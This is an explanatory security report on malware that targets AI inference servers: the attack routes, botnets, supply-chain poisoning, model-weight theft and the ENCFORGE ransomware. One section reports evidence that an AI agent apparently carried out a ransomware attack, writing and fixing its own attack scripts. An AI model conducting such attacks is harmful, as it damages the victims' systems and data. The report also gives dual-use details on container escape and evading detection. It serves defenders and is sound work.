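# Malware on AI Servers and the Security of Model Weights

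## What does an attacker control after taking over a server that runs an AI model?

Malware, or malicious software, acts against the owner of the machine it runs on. Attackers target servers that run AI models because these servers have expensive processors, which can also mine cryptocurrency, and often hold access keys for other paid services. Some also hold a model that its developer keeps secret. In August 2026, Microsoft (2026) described break-ins at three kinds of AI system: a gateway, a document-search system and a workflow engine. The attackers sought credentials in all three cases and also installed mining software in two. What an intruder gains depends on which part of an AI service they have entered and what privileges they have there.

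### The parts of an AI service

A language model consists of a fixed series of computations and a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training has adjusted. The files that store the weights are called a checkpoint. An inference server has to load these files into memory and run the computations to produce an answer.

Suppose an employee types a question into a company's internal assistant. The assistant sends the text, called the prompt, to an AI gateway, a server that connects the company's applications to several models. The gateway checks that the application may use the requested model and adds the access key that the model's host requires. It then forwards the request to an outside developer's servers or, if the company runs the model itself, to an inference server on machines the company owns or rents.

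vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server, splits its work between two processes, according to *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026). A front-end receives the prompt and cuts it into tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. An engine core runs the model on a GPU, the type of processor that does most AI computation. The model produces its answer one token at a time, and the GPU rereads all the weights for each token, according to the survey *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026). The server streams the tokens back to the employee as they appear. Large models do not fit on one GPU, so operators typically split the weights across several, as *WarmServe* (2025) explains.

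Software reads the weights from storage into the server's ordinary memory, then copies them to the GPU. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, point out that this happens once, when the service starts. The weights then stay unencrypted in GPU memory for as long as the service runs, and answering requests never changes them. Long-term copies usually sit in a model registry or artifact repository. Microsoft, in a post on its Tech Community site, calls these file stores a high-value target, though operators often consider them safe because users never reach them directly.

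An orchestrator decides which machine runs what. *Tangram* (2025) describes a design in which controller machines track free GPUs and the state of every running model, while worker machines do the inference. When a request arrives for a model no worker has loaded, the controller looks for idle GPUs and assigns the model to them. Most of these components hold credentials. The gateway has keys for outside models, the orchestrator commonly passes passwords to the jobs it starts, and an inference server needs a way to read the registry.

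### Starting and stopping a copy

An instance is one running copy of a model. It begins when software loads the weights into memory and ends when the process holding them stops. Starting or stopping instances, which people sometimes call waking or killing a model, doesn't change the files on disk, so a new instance loaded from them is the same model as the last.

Platforms start and stop instances all day to save resources. Kim and colleagues use "serverless" for a platform that starts a worker for a model only when requests arrive and stops it when they cease, so that many models can share the same GPUs. In their measurements on vLLM, a start took between 57 seconds, for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and 85 seconds, for one with 14 billion. Loading the weights took only 5 to 11% of that time. For a model with seven billion parameters, loading took 6.9 of the 74.3 seconds, and most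 of the rest went to compiling the model, setting up the software and measuring the remaining GPU memory. Once a model is ready, it produces the first token of an answer within 0.08 to 0.81 seconds, according to *InstantInfer* (2026).

The same paper lists a burst of requests, new weights or settings, and a crash as the ordinary reasons to start a fresh instance. Many operators therefore already have a routine for handling an instance that an attacker causes to fail. If the platform restarts failed instances automatically, the operator may lose about a minute of service, the requests in progress, and the temporary memory that the server keeps for them.

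There are also quicker ways to suspend a model. vLLM (2025) presented a sleep mode for operators who have two models and a GPU with room for only one, since a full reload at each switch would take 30 to 100 seconds or more. According to vLLM's documentation, *Sleep Mode*, the first level of sleep moves the weights from the GPU to ordinary memory, while the second discards them, so the server must reload them after waking. A single web request to an address ending in "sleep" or "wake_up" suspends or wakes the model, and the documentation's example requests carry no password or key. These addresses exist only if the operator starts the server in development mode, and the documentation warns against exposing them to users. If an operator exposes them anyway, an outsider could suspend the model without installing anything.

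Starting an instance requires more than stopping one, because it takes permission to run a job, read access to the weights and enough free GPU memory. None of this requires special knowledge of AI. The permissions are ordinary administrative privileges, and an intruder who acquires them can do what the administrator could.

### How large the weights are

The size of a model's weights follows from a simple product:

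size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with one trillion parameters takes up 2 trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes (TB). Storing each parameter in fewer bits, known as quantization, reduces this to 1 TB at 8 bits and 0.5 TB at 4 bits, usually with some loss of accuracy. Actual file sizes differ a little from these figures because developers often keep some parts of a model at higher precision. A model with seven billion parameters needs 14 gigabytes at 16 bits, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

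The American research organisation RAND (2024) estimated that the weights of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, take up terabytes. It relied on an outside estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.

Model weights are much larger than most of what intruders steal. An access key is a line of text that an intruder can send out in one message. In the gateway case, the intruders sent out database records in small encoded pieces. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) considers an intruder who has reached the unencrypted weights on an inference server but cannot copy them in person onto a USB drive. The intruder must send the whole model over the server's network connection, which may take a long time if the operator limits outgoing traffic. The paper assumes that part of a model is worth far less than all of it. Splitting a model across machines can add another obstacle,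 because each machine's GPUs then hold only some of the weights.

### Kinds of malware and kinds of harm

A virus is a program that copies itself into other programs or files and becomes active only when its host program runs, according to the definitions in the *virus* entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Newspapers often use the word more broadly, for any malicious program. A worm is a complete program that spreads across networks by itself, typically through flaws in software or in login systems, as IEEE's *Worm* page explains.

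A botnet is a group of infected machines under one operator's remote control. The Center for Internet Security's *Critical Infrastructure Caught in a Botnet* lists cryptocurrency mining, espionage and flooding websites with traffic among its uses. Ransomware is malware used for extortion. In *Ransomware Risk Management*, Fisher, Souppaya and colleagues (2026) describe attackers who encrypt an organisation's data and demand payment to restore access, and who may also steal the data and demand payment not to disclose it. One piece of malware can fit several of these terms. For example, a worm can build a botnet, which its operator can then use to deliver ransomware. Much other malware fits none of them. In the document-search case that Microsoft described, the attackers altered the startup files of RAGFlow, the application they had entered, so that hidden code would load with it. A virus might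 do the same, but Microsoft does not describe this code as copying itself.

An attacker who controls a server that runs an AI model can directly disrupt access to the model, make its output wrong or learn private information. Apostol Vassilev of NIST sorts attacks on AI models by these three goals. They are nearly the same as the harms in NIST's definition of malware, which is intended to compromise a system's availability, integrity or confidentiality. Much of NIST's taxonomy, as summarized by the OECD, covers attacks that work through training data or prompts, which an attacker who controls the server does not need to use.

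Loss of confidentiality means that the attacker reads or copies weights, access keys, or the prompts and documents that users send. Unlike a stolen key, stolen weights can't be canceled.

Integrity is lost when the attacker changes something and the operator continues to trust it. In an example from Microsoft's Tech Community post, an intruder replaces a stored model file with one that looks legitimate and misbehaves only under particular conditions. The operator can repair the damage by restoring a clean copy, but only if someone notices the change.

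Loss of availability is easier to notice. The attacker can stop instances, delete or encrypt the weights, or run a cryptocurrency miner that uses up the computing power. An operator who has another copy of the weights can load the model again. RAND's study covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, not integrity or availability. Its five security levels therefore grade protection against theft, and a developer's claim to have reached one of them is little evidence of protection against sabotage.

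### Levels of control over a server

An intruder may command one program, one container, one machine or a whole cluster, and what they can reach differs at each step.

The gateway Microsoft described ran LiteLLM, a common gateway product. The attackers ran commands inside the gateway's process, probably through known flaws in an exposed installation. They then read its environment, the list of settings that a program receives when it starts, where operators often put keys. The settings included the address and password of the gateway's database, which the attackers used to copy records of models and of the virtual keys that the gateway issues to in-house applications. They also added their own login key to a service account so that they could return. All of this can happen on a machine that holds no weights. When a gateway passes requests to an outside developer, a stolen key lets the thief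 query the model at the key owner's expense but not download it.

Many AI programs run in containers. A container gives a program its own view of files and processes but shares the core of the operating system with other containers on the machine. The intruders in the RAGFlow case worked inside a container and recorded the keys for model providers as administrators typed them in. They also added login keys to the container. Microsoft notes that how useful these remained depended on the container's privileges and on the boundary between the container and its host, the machine it runs on. If a container holds an inference server, an intruder inside it can probably read the model's weights, since the server must be able to read them. Other models on the same machine may stay out of reach.

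How well a container confines an attacker depends on its configuration. In the remaining case, the workflow engine Kestra had access to the Docker socket, which programs use to control the container software. From inside Kestra, the attackers used the socket to list other containers and read the secrets in their settings. A program with full use of that socket can usually also start a new container with the host's files attached, which removes most of the original container's protection.

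An attacker who controls the host has administrator's rights over its disks, its memory and every container on it. Jain and colleagues, who propose scrambling the layout of weights in GPU memory, concede that an attacker with full control of the host's operating system can defeat any software-only defence of this type. Specialised hardware can limit what such an attacker can see. On rented machines, the developer of a model controls the software but not the equipment around it. Jain and colleagues cite research in which an observer reconstructed a neural network purely from the data passing between a server's main processor and its GPU, without taking over the server.

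An attacker with full administrative rights over an orchestrator can control the whole cluster. They can start or stop instances on every worker machine, run their own jobs next to the models, and usually read the secrets that the orchestrator distributes. An account with rights over a single project gives much less access. The software pipelines that prepare and deploy models pose a similar risk because, according to Microsoft's Tech Community post, they often run with elevated permissions and can reach storage, computing power and secrets across a cloud account. None of Microsoft's three cases involved this much access. The Kestra intruders reached neighbouring containers, but Microsoft reports no takeover of a GPU cluster.

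### Open and closed weights

How much an infection matters depends partly on whether the server's model is public. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so a thief would gain nothing by stealing them, and RAND sees no value in securing particular copies once a model is public. The server's owner can still lose computing power, keys, users' data and the service itself, and can unknowingly run an altered model. Kim and colleagues note, however, that many models on cloud platforms are fine-tuned variants of open models or were trained for a particular customer. Operators may overlook that the weights of these variants can be private even when the original model is public. The weights are also small enough to copy quickly.

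With a closed-weight model, the main loss is the secrecy of the weights. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense and needs only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (how its computations are arranged), which the weights' structure may reveal. The thief can also use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

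Most machines that use a closed model, however, do not hold its weights. A company that reaches the model through a gateway has only a key. The weights sit on servers that the developer runs, often, according to Jain and colleagues, in data centres that belong to someone else, with copies on many accelerators to keep up with demand. Malware on a customer's server can spend the customer's money on the model, but to take the weights, an attacker has to get into the machines that serve or store them.

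## How does malware get onto AI servers and spread between them?

Most of the infections that researchers have recorded on AI servers began after the operator left a control interface open to the internet, failed to patch a known flaw, or installed a package or loaded a model file that contained hidden code. The same malware often attacks databases and other ordinary software too.

### Control interfaces open to the internet

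Ray is an open-source orchestrator that many companies use to spread AI work across a cluster. A user submits a job, which can be any program or command, and Ray runs it on machines in the cluster. Ray's developers expected only trusted users on a private network to reach the interface that accepts jobs, so the interface did not require a password. But many operators put the interface on the public internet, where anyone who finds it can submit a job.

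The security company Oligo saw attackers doing this in late 2023 and named the campaign ShadowRay. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign, which the two Oligo researchers found in November 2025. Different attackers had been running it, possibly since September 2024.

These attackers first looked for clusters that would run their commands. They sent a small job to Ray servers across the internet, telling each one to contact a website that records its visitors. If a server contacted the site, the attackers knew it had run the job, and they submitted larger ones. When a job failed, Ray's log showed the reason, often a missing permission, and the attackers corrected their code and tried again. Lumelsky and Elbaz think a language model wrote much of this code, because it contained the kind of explanatory comments that such models add. The comments are suggestive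 but not conclusive, since people write them too.

In this campaign, the malware spread through Ray's own scheduler, so it didn't need the additional flaw or stolen password that malware usually needs to move between machines. The attackers' job got a list of the machines running in the cluster from Ray, then submitted a copy of the malware for each one, using an ordinary option that ties a job to a particular machine. One infected cluster had more than a thousand machines and would cost over $3 million a year to rent.

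The malware counted the cluster's processors and GPUs and claimed 60% of them for mining cryptocurrency. Lumelsky and Elbaz interpret this as a way to avoid notice, since the owner's jobs could continue on the rest. The cap did not limit the load on each machine. On the largest cluster, the researchers saw processors at full load on 60% of the machines, which an operator could have spotted by checking machines individually. GPU use was harder to see. Ray's dashboard showed 0% use on a system where 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory were occupied, apparently because the miner ran as a separate process that the dashboard did not count. The attackers also named their programs after routine Linux processes and shut down rival groups' miners on the same machines.

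Every 15 minutes, each infected machine downloaded a script from GitLab, a site where programmers store code, and ran it. This restored any malware the owner had removed and let the attackers update every machine by editing one file. GitLab closed the attackers' account on 5 November 2025 after Oligo reported it. Five days later they were using GitHub, a similar site. GitHub blocked them on 17 November, but they opened a new account within two hours. They had also added their own login keys to some machines, so they did not depend entirely on these accounts.

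Infected clusters then sent test jobs to other Ray servers. Lumelsky and Elbaz call this a self-propagating worm, but in the sequence they describe, a successful test alerts the attackers, who then send the full malware to the new victim. The infection may therefore depend on servers that the attackers run, in which case it is not strictly a worm.

The attackers also copied credentials that gave full control of a company's production database, and the researchers found many cloud credentials and security tokens that the attackers could access. Some machines stored the weights of private models. One had access to a network drive with a 240-gigabyte compressed archive of source code, models and datasets that represented several years of a company's work. (Oligo claims the archive would unpack to petabytes, which would require an implausible compression ratio of more than 4,000 to 1.) Lumelsky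 and Elbaz say the attackers could have stolen the models, but report no evidence that the models were stolen.

### The dispute over Ray

Ray's maintainers dispute that the open job interface is a flaw. Ray is meant to run the code that users submit, and the maintainers tell operators to enforce security and isolation outside the cluster. After Oligo's first report, they published configuration advice but left the interface unchanged. Several public databases of software flaws, including the US government's, list the open interface as a vulnerability, with a note that the maintainers disagree.

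Oligo's complaint is that companies normally deal with a flawed program by installing a fixed version, and it could point to none for this flaw. Tools that scan code for flaws do not help either, because Ray is working as intended. Oligo has an interest in this argument because it sells a product that monitors running programs, but the second campaign supports the argument. According to Datadog's *N4D Mesh Controller* (2026), Ray has offered authentication by token, a secret sent with each request, since version 2.52.0. The maintainers are right that software for running jobs has to run code, but they could still have required a password from the start. A warning in the documentation was a poor substitute, given how many operators ignored it.

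### How many servers are exposed

Lumelsky and Elbaz report both "over 200,000" and "more than 230,000" Ray servers reachable from the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The data come from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Some of these servers are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract and record attackers. Oligo confirmed only a portion of the servers as vulnerable or already compromised, and it gives no total for infected clusters. The figures therefore count the servers an attacker could try, and the number of victims may be far smaller.

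Counts for other AI software have the same limitation. In *33K Exposed LiteLLM Deployments and the C2 Servers*, the security firm Hunt.io found 33,688 installations of the LiteLLM gateway facing the internet. Some may be meant to accept outside connections, and many presumably require a key. The difference between exposure and danger is clearer for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI applications to call outside tools such as databases. The Hacker News reports that Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted 12,520 reachable MCP services in late April 2026 and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Only about 90 advertised a tool that runs commands on the host.

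Decoy systems also help measure how often attackers look for AI servers. The security company GreyNoise set up an imitation AI system and logged more than 91,000 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies* (2026). Tens of thousands of these sessions came from just two IP addresses. They sent harmless questions, such as how many states the US has, to learn which models answered and whether a gateway was giving free access to paid models. Another group tried to make the system contact a server under the group's control, as the ShadowRay attackers had done, though GreyNoise noted that legitimate researchers use this test too. A large number of sessions can therefore come from very few people, some of whom may only be curious.

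The internet company Akamai recorded a complete attack on a honeypot that imitated Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models on one's own machine. The attackers sent requests to the function that creates customised models and made the server download and run an installer. The malware then ran from memory and deleted the installed file, which made it harder for antivirus software to find. It limited its cryptocurrency miner to 50% of the processor and checked every 15 minutes that the miner was still running. Infected machines passed messages to one another instead of reporting to a central server, so defenders had no single address to block. Because Akamai observed the attack on a honeypot, its evidence doesn't show how many real Ollama servers were infected.

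### Known flaws left unpatched

A login requirement does not protect a server if a software flaw lets attackers bypass it. The LiteLLM gateway had a function for testing connections to outside tools that would run a command contained in the request on the gateway's machine, without checking whether the sender had the right role. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* (2026) reports that LiteLLM released a fix in April 2026 and that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of flaws under active attack in June. According to the consultancy Ankura (2026), attackers combined this flaw with another to get in without logging in.

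PoeLLM probably got into LiteLLM servers mainly this way. Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the telecommunications company Lumen, has tracked this malware since it appeared in April. Help Net Security's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (2026) summarises the findings. Most victims appeared to be running vulnerable versions of LiteLLM or Ollama. Hundreds of others ran Gotenberg, which converts documents to PDF, or Gitea, which stores code. Lumen has not explained how the malware entered Ollama. PoeLLM's operator began scanning the internet widely in May, after the LiteLLM fix came out, so anyone who installed the fix promptly would probably have escaped the attack on that flaw.

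An infected server mines cryptocurrency and also searches for other vulnerable servers to attack. Lumen discovered the campaign when it saw a compromised security appliance contact an unfamiliar server and soon afterwards start scanning for new victims. More recently, groups of infected machines have begun guessing passwords on login pages, though this seems to be at an early stage.

PoeLLM is named for the way infected machines find the server that controls them. The malware reads a poem that the operator posted on GitHub, picks out four words at set positions and converts each into a number using a built-in dictionary. The four numbers form the address of the current server. Defenders could permanently block a fixed address, but the operator has changed the words 11 times, each time moving the whole botnet to a new server without updating the malware. As with ShadowRay 2.0, the malware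 relies on a site that many companies use every day and are unlikely to block.

The botnet has infected more than 3,400 servers since April. Ankura puts the peak at about 800 active servers a day, which better indicates the botnet's strength at any one time. Lumen's researchers attribute its growth to the variety of software it attacks. In TechRadar's *'This is a first for us'*, they argue that a campaign based on one or two flaws might soon have run out of victims.

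### NadMesh: the operator's claims and the measurements

NadMesh, a botnet that spread rapidly in early July 2026, has more than 20 ways of breaking in. Some exploit unpatched flaws, while others use open interfaces or guess weak passwords. *NadMesh Botnet Analysis* (2026), from XLab at the Chinese security company QiAnXin, reports that the program controlling the botnet searches Shodan for servers running Ollama, the image generator ComfyUI and several other AI programs. It places their addresses near the top of its list of machines to scan, below only those that its bots have already found vulnerable.

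Every five minutes, the botnet's controller adds more scans in the parts of the internet that have produced the most vulnerable machines. If ten attempts on one address produce nothing, it treats the address as a honeypot and stops. An infected machine without instructions keeps scanning addresses at random. The malware installs itself in three separate ways, so that if the owner removes one, the others restore it.

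MCP servers are NadMesh's highest-priority targets. An attacker can take over an MCP server without exploiting a flaw if the server offers a tool for running commands and does not require a login. NadMesh requests the server's list of tools and calls the one that runs commands. Datadog, a monitoring company, confirmed this by running a July version of NadMesh in a sealed laboratory with imitation services. The malware sent the tool a test command and reported the result to an imitation controller.

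In another test, Datadog blocked every outgoing connection and ran NadMesh for two minutes. The malware tried 22,831 times to reach 742 addresses without instructions, so its scanning does not depend on the controller. Datadog also set up imitations of Ollama, ComfyUI and another image generator. NadMesh checked whether these programs were present, but Datadog did not see it break into them. However, the malware may attack them only when instructed to, and the imitation controller never gave it any tasks.

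XLab also published a screenshot of the operator's dashboard from 10 July. The figures are the operator's own claims, and The Hacker News found that they contradict one another. The dashboard showed 17,700 successful and attempted deployments in total, but 95,700 in the previous 24 hours. It gave the number of active bots as both 16 and 12, and listed 12,100 exploitable MCP services in one place and 21 MCP vulnerabilities in another. The operator also claimed 3,811 different access keys for Amazon's cloud. That figure was consistent across the dashboard, but nobody outside the operation has confirmed it.

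XLab's sensors independently recorded a rise in the number of addresses sending out NadMesh, from almost none in late June to about 139 a day in early July. This is not a count of infected machines, since the sensors cover only part of the internet. About 30% of the recorded attack attempts targeted the container software Docker, 22% targeted Jenkins, a program that automates software builds, and less than 1% went through MCP. NadMesh's operator clearly looks for AI servers and collects what they hold, but most of the attacks XLab recorded would have threatened any company with a badly configured server.

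The evidence of infected AI servers is stronger for PoeLLM than for NadMesh, because Lumen counted PoeLLM's victims using its own network data. The best evidence on NadMesh is about its code and attempted attacks.

### Packages that carry malware

Malware can enter a server inside a trusted program that the operator downloads, even if every interface is closed and every fix is installed. Most AI software is written in the programming language Python and relies on packages, ready-made components that programmers download from a public index called PyPI. Automated systems often download the latest version of a package whenever they build or deploy software. Someone who gains control of a popular package's release process can therefore put code on many machines at once, including machines that no outsider can reach directly.

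On 24 March 2026, attackers published two poisoned versions of the LiteLLM package, which LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) identifies as 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. In such attacks, the attackers take over the accounts of a package's owners and publish altered versions in their name, according to Securelist (2026), the research site of the security company Kaspersky. Hunt.io attributes the LiteLLM attack to a group called TeamPCP, which had compromised Trivy, a tool that checks software for security problems, earlier that month.

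Once the LiteLLM package was installed, the hidden code ran every time any Python program started in the same environment, even if nobody used LiteLLM, as NHS Digital (2026) warned British health organisations. The code could also survive a restart of the machine. It collected cloud access tokens, login keys and secrets from Kubernetes, a widely used orchestrator, according to Palo Alto Networks' security research team, Unit 42. It also gave the attackers a way to move through the rest of the cluster.

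Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's founders say PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026, *Security Townhall Updates*), while the times NHS Digital gives imply three hours. The difference matters because LiteLLM is downloaded more than 95 million times a month, according to its documentation. At that average rate, users would download it about 88,000 times in 40 minutes and 390,000 times in three hours, though many would get older, clean versions.

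Estimates of the damage are hard to check. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, reports 434,000 affected software pipelines. That is more than the total downloads expected in three hours, so the figure may count something other than separate installations. The evidence that secrets leaked is firmer. Infostealers (2026), a site that follows credential theft, examined 153 gigabytes of stolen data and found cloud and AI provider keys in plain text. The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) reports that Meta suspended some of its AI data work because the breach had put training secrets at risk.

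LiteLLM responded with a new release process that had isolated environments and stricter checks, but attackers compromised its releases again on 21 October 2026. *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 1.107.0 included malware that stole credentials and loaded tools for running further commands. That version reached both PyPI and the registry from which operators download ready-made containers. The attack did not affect customers of the private enterprise version.

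Attackers have tampered with other AI packages in similar ways. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes a May 2026 campaign that poisoned more than 170 JavaScript packages and a Python package from the French AI developer Mistral. The malicious code in the Mistral package ran only when a program loaded the package, so a machine that had installed it without using it was safer than one with the poisoned LiteLLM. The Next Web reports that attackers also controlled PyTorch Lightning, a package for training models, for 42 minutes.

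These cases make it hard for careful operators to decide how quickly to update. Those who updated LiteLLM quickly in April were protected against the flaw that PoeLLM probably used, but anyone who updated immediately on 24 March could have installed malware.

### Model files that run code

A model file can also carry malware if its format can store instructions as well as numbers. Python programmers have long saved models with a method called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and an attacker can add malicious ones that the computer runs as it loads the file. Some newer formats, such as safetensors, store only the weights and a description of their layout, so loading them does not run code from the file.

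The main source of downloaded models is Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish one. The Next Web reports that the security company Protect AI scanned more than four million models there and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them, or roughly 1.3%. Scanners also flag features that an attacker could misuse, so a flagged model does not necessarily contain malware. Another company, JFrog, found just over 100 models that could run arbitrary code. Some confirmed cases gave an attacker remote control of the machine that loaded the model. Hugging Face scans uploaded files, but attackers have evaded its scanner by compressing malicious files in a format it did not handle.

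Attackers can also put malware in a program distributed with a model, rather than in the model itself. On 7 May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a Hugging Face repository that posed as OpenAI's genuine Privacy Filter release. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attackers had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added a script presented as a loader for the model. On Windows computers, the script downloaded a program that steals passwords and other private data.

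The repository appeared among the most popular on the site, with over 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in less than 18 hours. HiddenLayer believed that these figures were "almost certainly artificially inflated", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*. The number of victims therefore can't be inferred from the download count, though the count may have persuaded people to trust the repository. Because the malware ran on Windows, it probably threatened developers' own computers more than AI servers, most of which run Linux. But those computers may hold passwords and keys for the servers.

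### What the attackers wanted

The operators of these campaigns mostly wanted computing power and credentials. Lumen examined the first 900 PoeLLM victims and found that the main thing they shared was contact with a cryptocurrency mining service. The ShadowRay 2.0 attackers chose clusters with expensive GPUs and ranked first among more than 100 miners in one mining pool, a group that shares its earnings. They also took database passwords. According to Oligo, they had the opportunity to steal private models from the same machines, but Oligo doesn't report that they did.

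NadMesh's code focuses more on access to other systems. It gathers cloud keys, cluster tokens and the names of models that a server can use. Some model names in the operator's records have a label suggesting that the model runs in someone else's cloud. The LiteLLM packages also looked for credentials, as did the intruders in the gateway case Microsoft described. Their program searched the gateway's settings for words such as "token" and "password", then tried up to three tools to send the results out, in case one was missing or blocked.

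Ollama servers typically hold public weights and LiteLLM gateways often hold none, so many of these victims had no weights worth stealing. Attackers may still be more interested in private weights than the record suggests, because an owner has more chances to notice a miner that runs for weeks than someone who copies a file and leaves.

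## Can malware stop, destroy or alter the models on a server?

Malware can stop, destroy or alter the models on a server if it gets enough access. An operator can usually restart a stopped model within minutes, but weights that malware has encrypted are lost unless there is another copy or the attacker hands over the key. Alteration may do the most harm, because an altered model keeps answering and people may not notice the change.

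| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Does a restart fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the model's process | The account that runs the model, administrator's rights, or control of the orchestrator | Yes, unless the malware stops it again |
| Use up computing time or memory | Permission to run programs on the machine | No, the operator has to remove the competing program |
| Encrypt or delete the weight files | Permission to change those files | No, the operator needs another copy |
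| Replace the weight files | Permission to change those files | No, a restart loads the altered weights |
| Alter the inference software | Permission to change its files or memory | Only if the change is in memory alone |
| Flip bits in GPU memory | Permission to run programs on the same GPU, if it is a vulnerable type | Usually, but the attacker can repeat it |

### Stopping or starving a model

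On Linux, a program can stop other processes that run under the same user account, and an administrator can stop any process. An intruder who gets in through a flaw in the inference server usually runs commands under that server's account. They can therefore stop the model straight away, but they normally can't stop processes outside the server's container.

An orchestrator that restarts failed instances limits an outage to about a minute. But an intruder who controls the orchestrator can set the number of instances to zero, which stops it from starting new ones until someone changes the setting back.

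Malware such as cryptocurrency miners can also leave the model running but take resources the model needs. An inference server typically reserves its GPU memory when it starts, so a miner that arrives later mostly slows the model down. If the miner is already running, the model may not have enough memory to start. An operator who restarts a slow model without finding the miner could therefore be unable to bring it back up.

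Outsiders who can send requests to a server can slow it without malware by asking for many long answers at once, because the server has to run the model again for every token. Operators can contain this by limiting the length of answers and the number of requests from each user.

### ENCFORGE, ransomware for model files

An attacker needs permission to change the weight files in order to encrypt or delete them. An inference server often lacks this permission because it only has to read the files, but an administrator has it. An instance that has already copied its weights to the GPU can keep answering requests after the files on disk are gone, so the operator may not notice until the next restart. If no other copy exists, that restart would erase the last intact weights from GPU memory.

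ENCFORGE is ransomware whose targets include model files. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reports that an attacker tried to use it in July 2026. Clark leads threat research at Sysdig, which sells security software and named the attacker JADEPUFFER. At the start of that month, Clark had described an earlier campaign in *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026). ENCFORGE's ransom note gives the same email address as the note from the earlier campaign, which is the best evidence that one attacker was behind both.

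JADEPUFFER got in both times through Langflow, an open-source tool for building applications around language models. Versions before 1.3.0 let anyone who can reach the server run Python code on it without logging in. By July 2026, this flaw had been on CISA's list of flaws under active attack for more than a year.

In the first campaign, JADEPUFFER collected credentials from the Langflow server and then attacked a separate database server, where it encrypted 1,342 configuration records and deleted the originals. Its code displayed the encryption key once but never saved it or sent it anywhere, so Clark concludes that the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying.

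JADEPUFFER later returned to the same Langflow server, searched it for credentials again, and found a Docker socket, the control channel that the Kestra intruders had also used. It tried to download ENCFORGE into the Langflow container, but the download failed. Over the next five and a half minutes it wrote six scripts, each fixing a problem in the one before. The last was designed to create a new container with the host's whole disk attached and full rights over the host, then copy ENCFORGE to the host, run a trial scan, start the encryption and count the encrypted files.

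Sysdig obtained a copy of ENCFORGE from the attacker's server and analysed it. The program looks for about 180 types of file, including the main formats for model weights, training datasets and the indexes that document-search systems use. Safetensors, one of these formats, keeps hidden code out of a file but does not stop another program from encrypting it.

Clark believes that ENCFORGE was designed for AI systems rather than adapted to them. The program lets its user add file types, and its help text gives files from fine-tuning as an example, which The Hacker News also considers a sign of deliberate targeting. The AI formats were clearly included on purpose, but the list of targeted file types also covers Apple office documents and password stores. The Windows programs that ENCFORGE would close before encrypting include Word and Outlook, so it could be used against an ordinary company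 too.

Like other ransomware, ENCFORGE saves time by encrypting only selected regions of each file. This matters for weights because a single file can take up many gigabytes. The other regions stay readable, but a model with gaps in its weights is unlikely to work. ENCFORGE locks its encryption key with a second key, and only the holder of the matching private key can unlock it. A victim who paid might therefore get the files back, unlike the victim of the first campaign.

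The program has no code for sending data over a network, so it cannot steal weights by itself. Clark found no sign that JADEPUFFER copied data out by other means during the session.

### Did an AI agent run the attack?

Clark describes the first campaign as ransomware that a language model ran from beginning to end. Part of his evidence is that the attack code was full of comments that explained each step and identified the most valuable databases. As with ShadowRay 2.0, such comments are only suggestive, because even if a language model wrote the code, a person could have asked for it and run it by hand.

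The speed of the corrections is better evidence. JADEPUFFER created an administrator account but could not log in, probably because its script had stored an empty password. Thirty-one seconds after the failed login, it sent 15 lines of code that deleted the account and created the password by a different method, and the next login worked. A fixed script can retry a step but can rarely diagnose an unexpected failure, and few people could diagnose one and write the repair in half a minute. Sysdig saw this pattern repeatedly among more than 600 separate pieces of code.

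Clark also says that JADEPUFFER responded to "planted" text on the server in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text. This would rule out a simple scanning program, but not a person. Clark does not disclose what the text said or how JADEPUFFER responded.

The payment address in the ransom note is a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation, so a language model may have reproduced it from its training data. But the address also belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoins. Clark leaves open whether the attacker controls that wallet.

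There is good evidence that an AI agent chose and carried out most of the individual steps, but weaker evidence that it acted without human help. Someone presumably set up the agent and the servers it used. Sysdig also does not know where JADEPUFFER got the administrator's password for the database, and a person may have supplied it.

### Did ENCFORGE encrypt anything?

The published evidence does not show that ENCFORGE encrypted any models. As The Hacker News points out, Sysdig observed one session, named no victim and did not publish the number of encrypted files, although JADEPUFFER's last script was supposed to count them. The Hacker News concludes that encryption was attempted. It asked Sysdig for more detail but had received no answer when it published.

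ENCFORGE may not have reached the host. The last script would have copied the program from the container, but Clark's record shows that the file was missing there after the failed download. JADEPUFFER had asked its server for a file called "lockd", but the file there was called ".lockd". Unless JADEPUFFER downloaded it again under the right name, the script had nothing to copy. Sysdig may have unpublished evidence of a second download.

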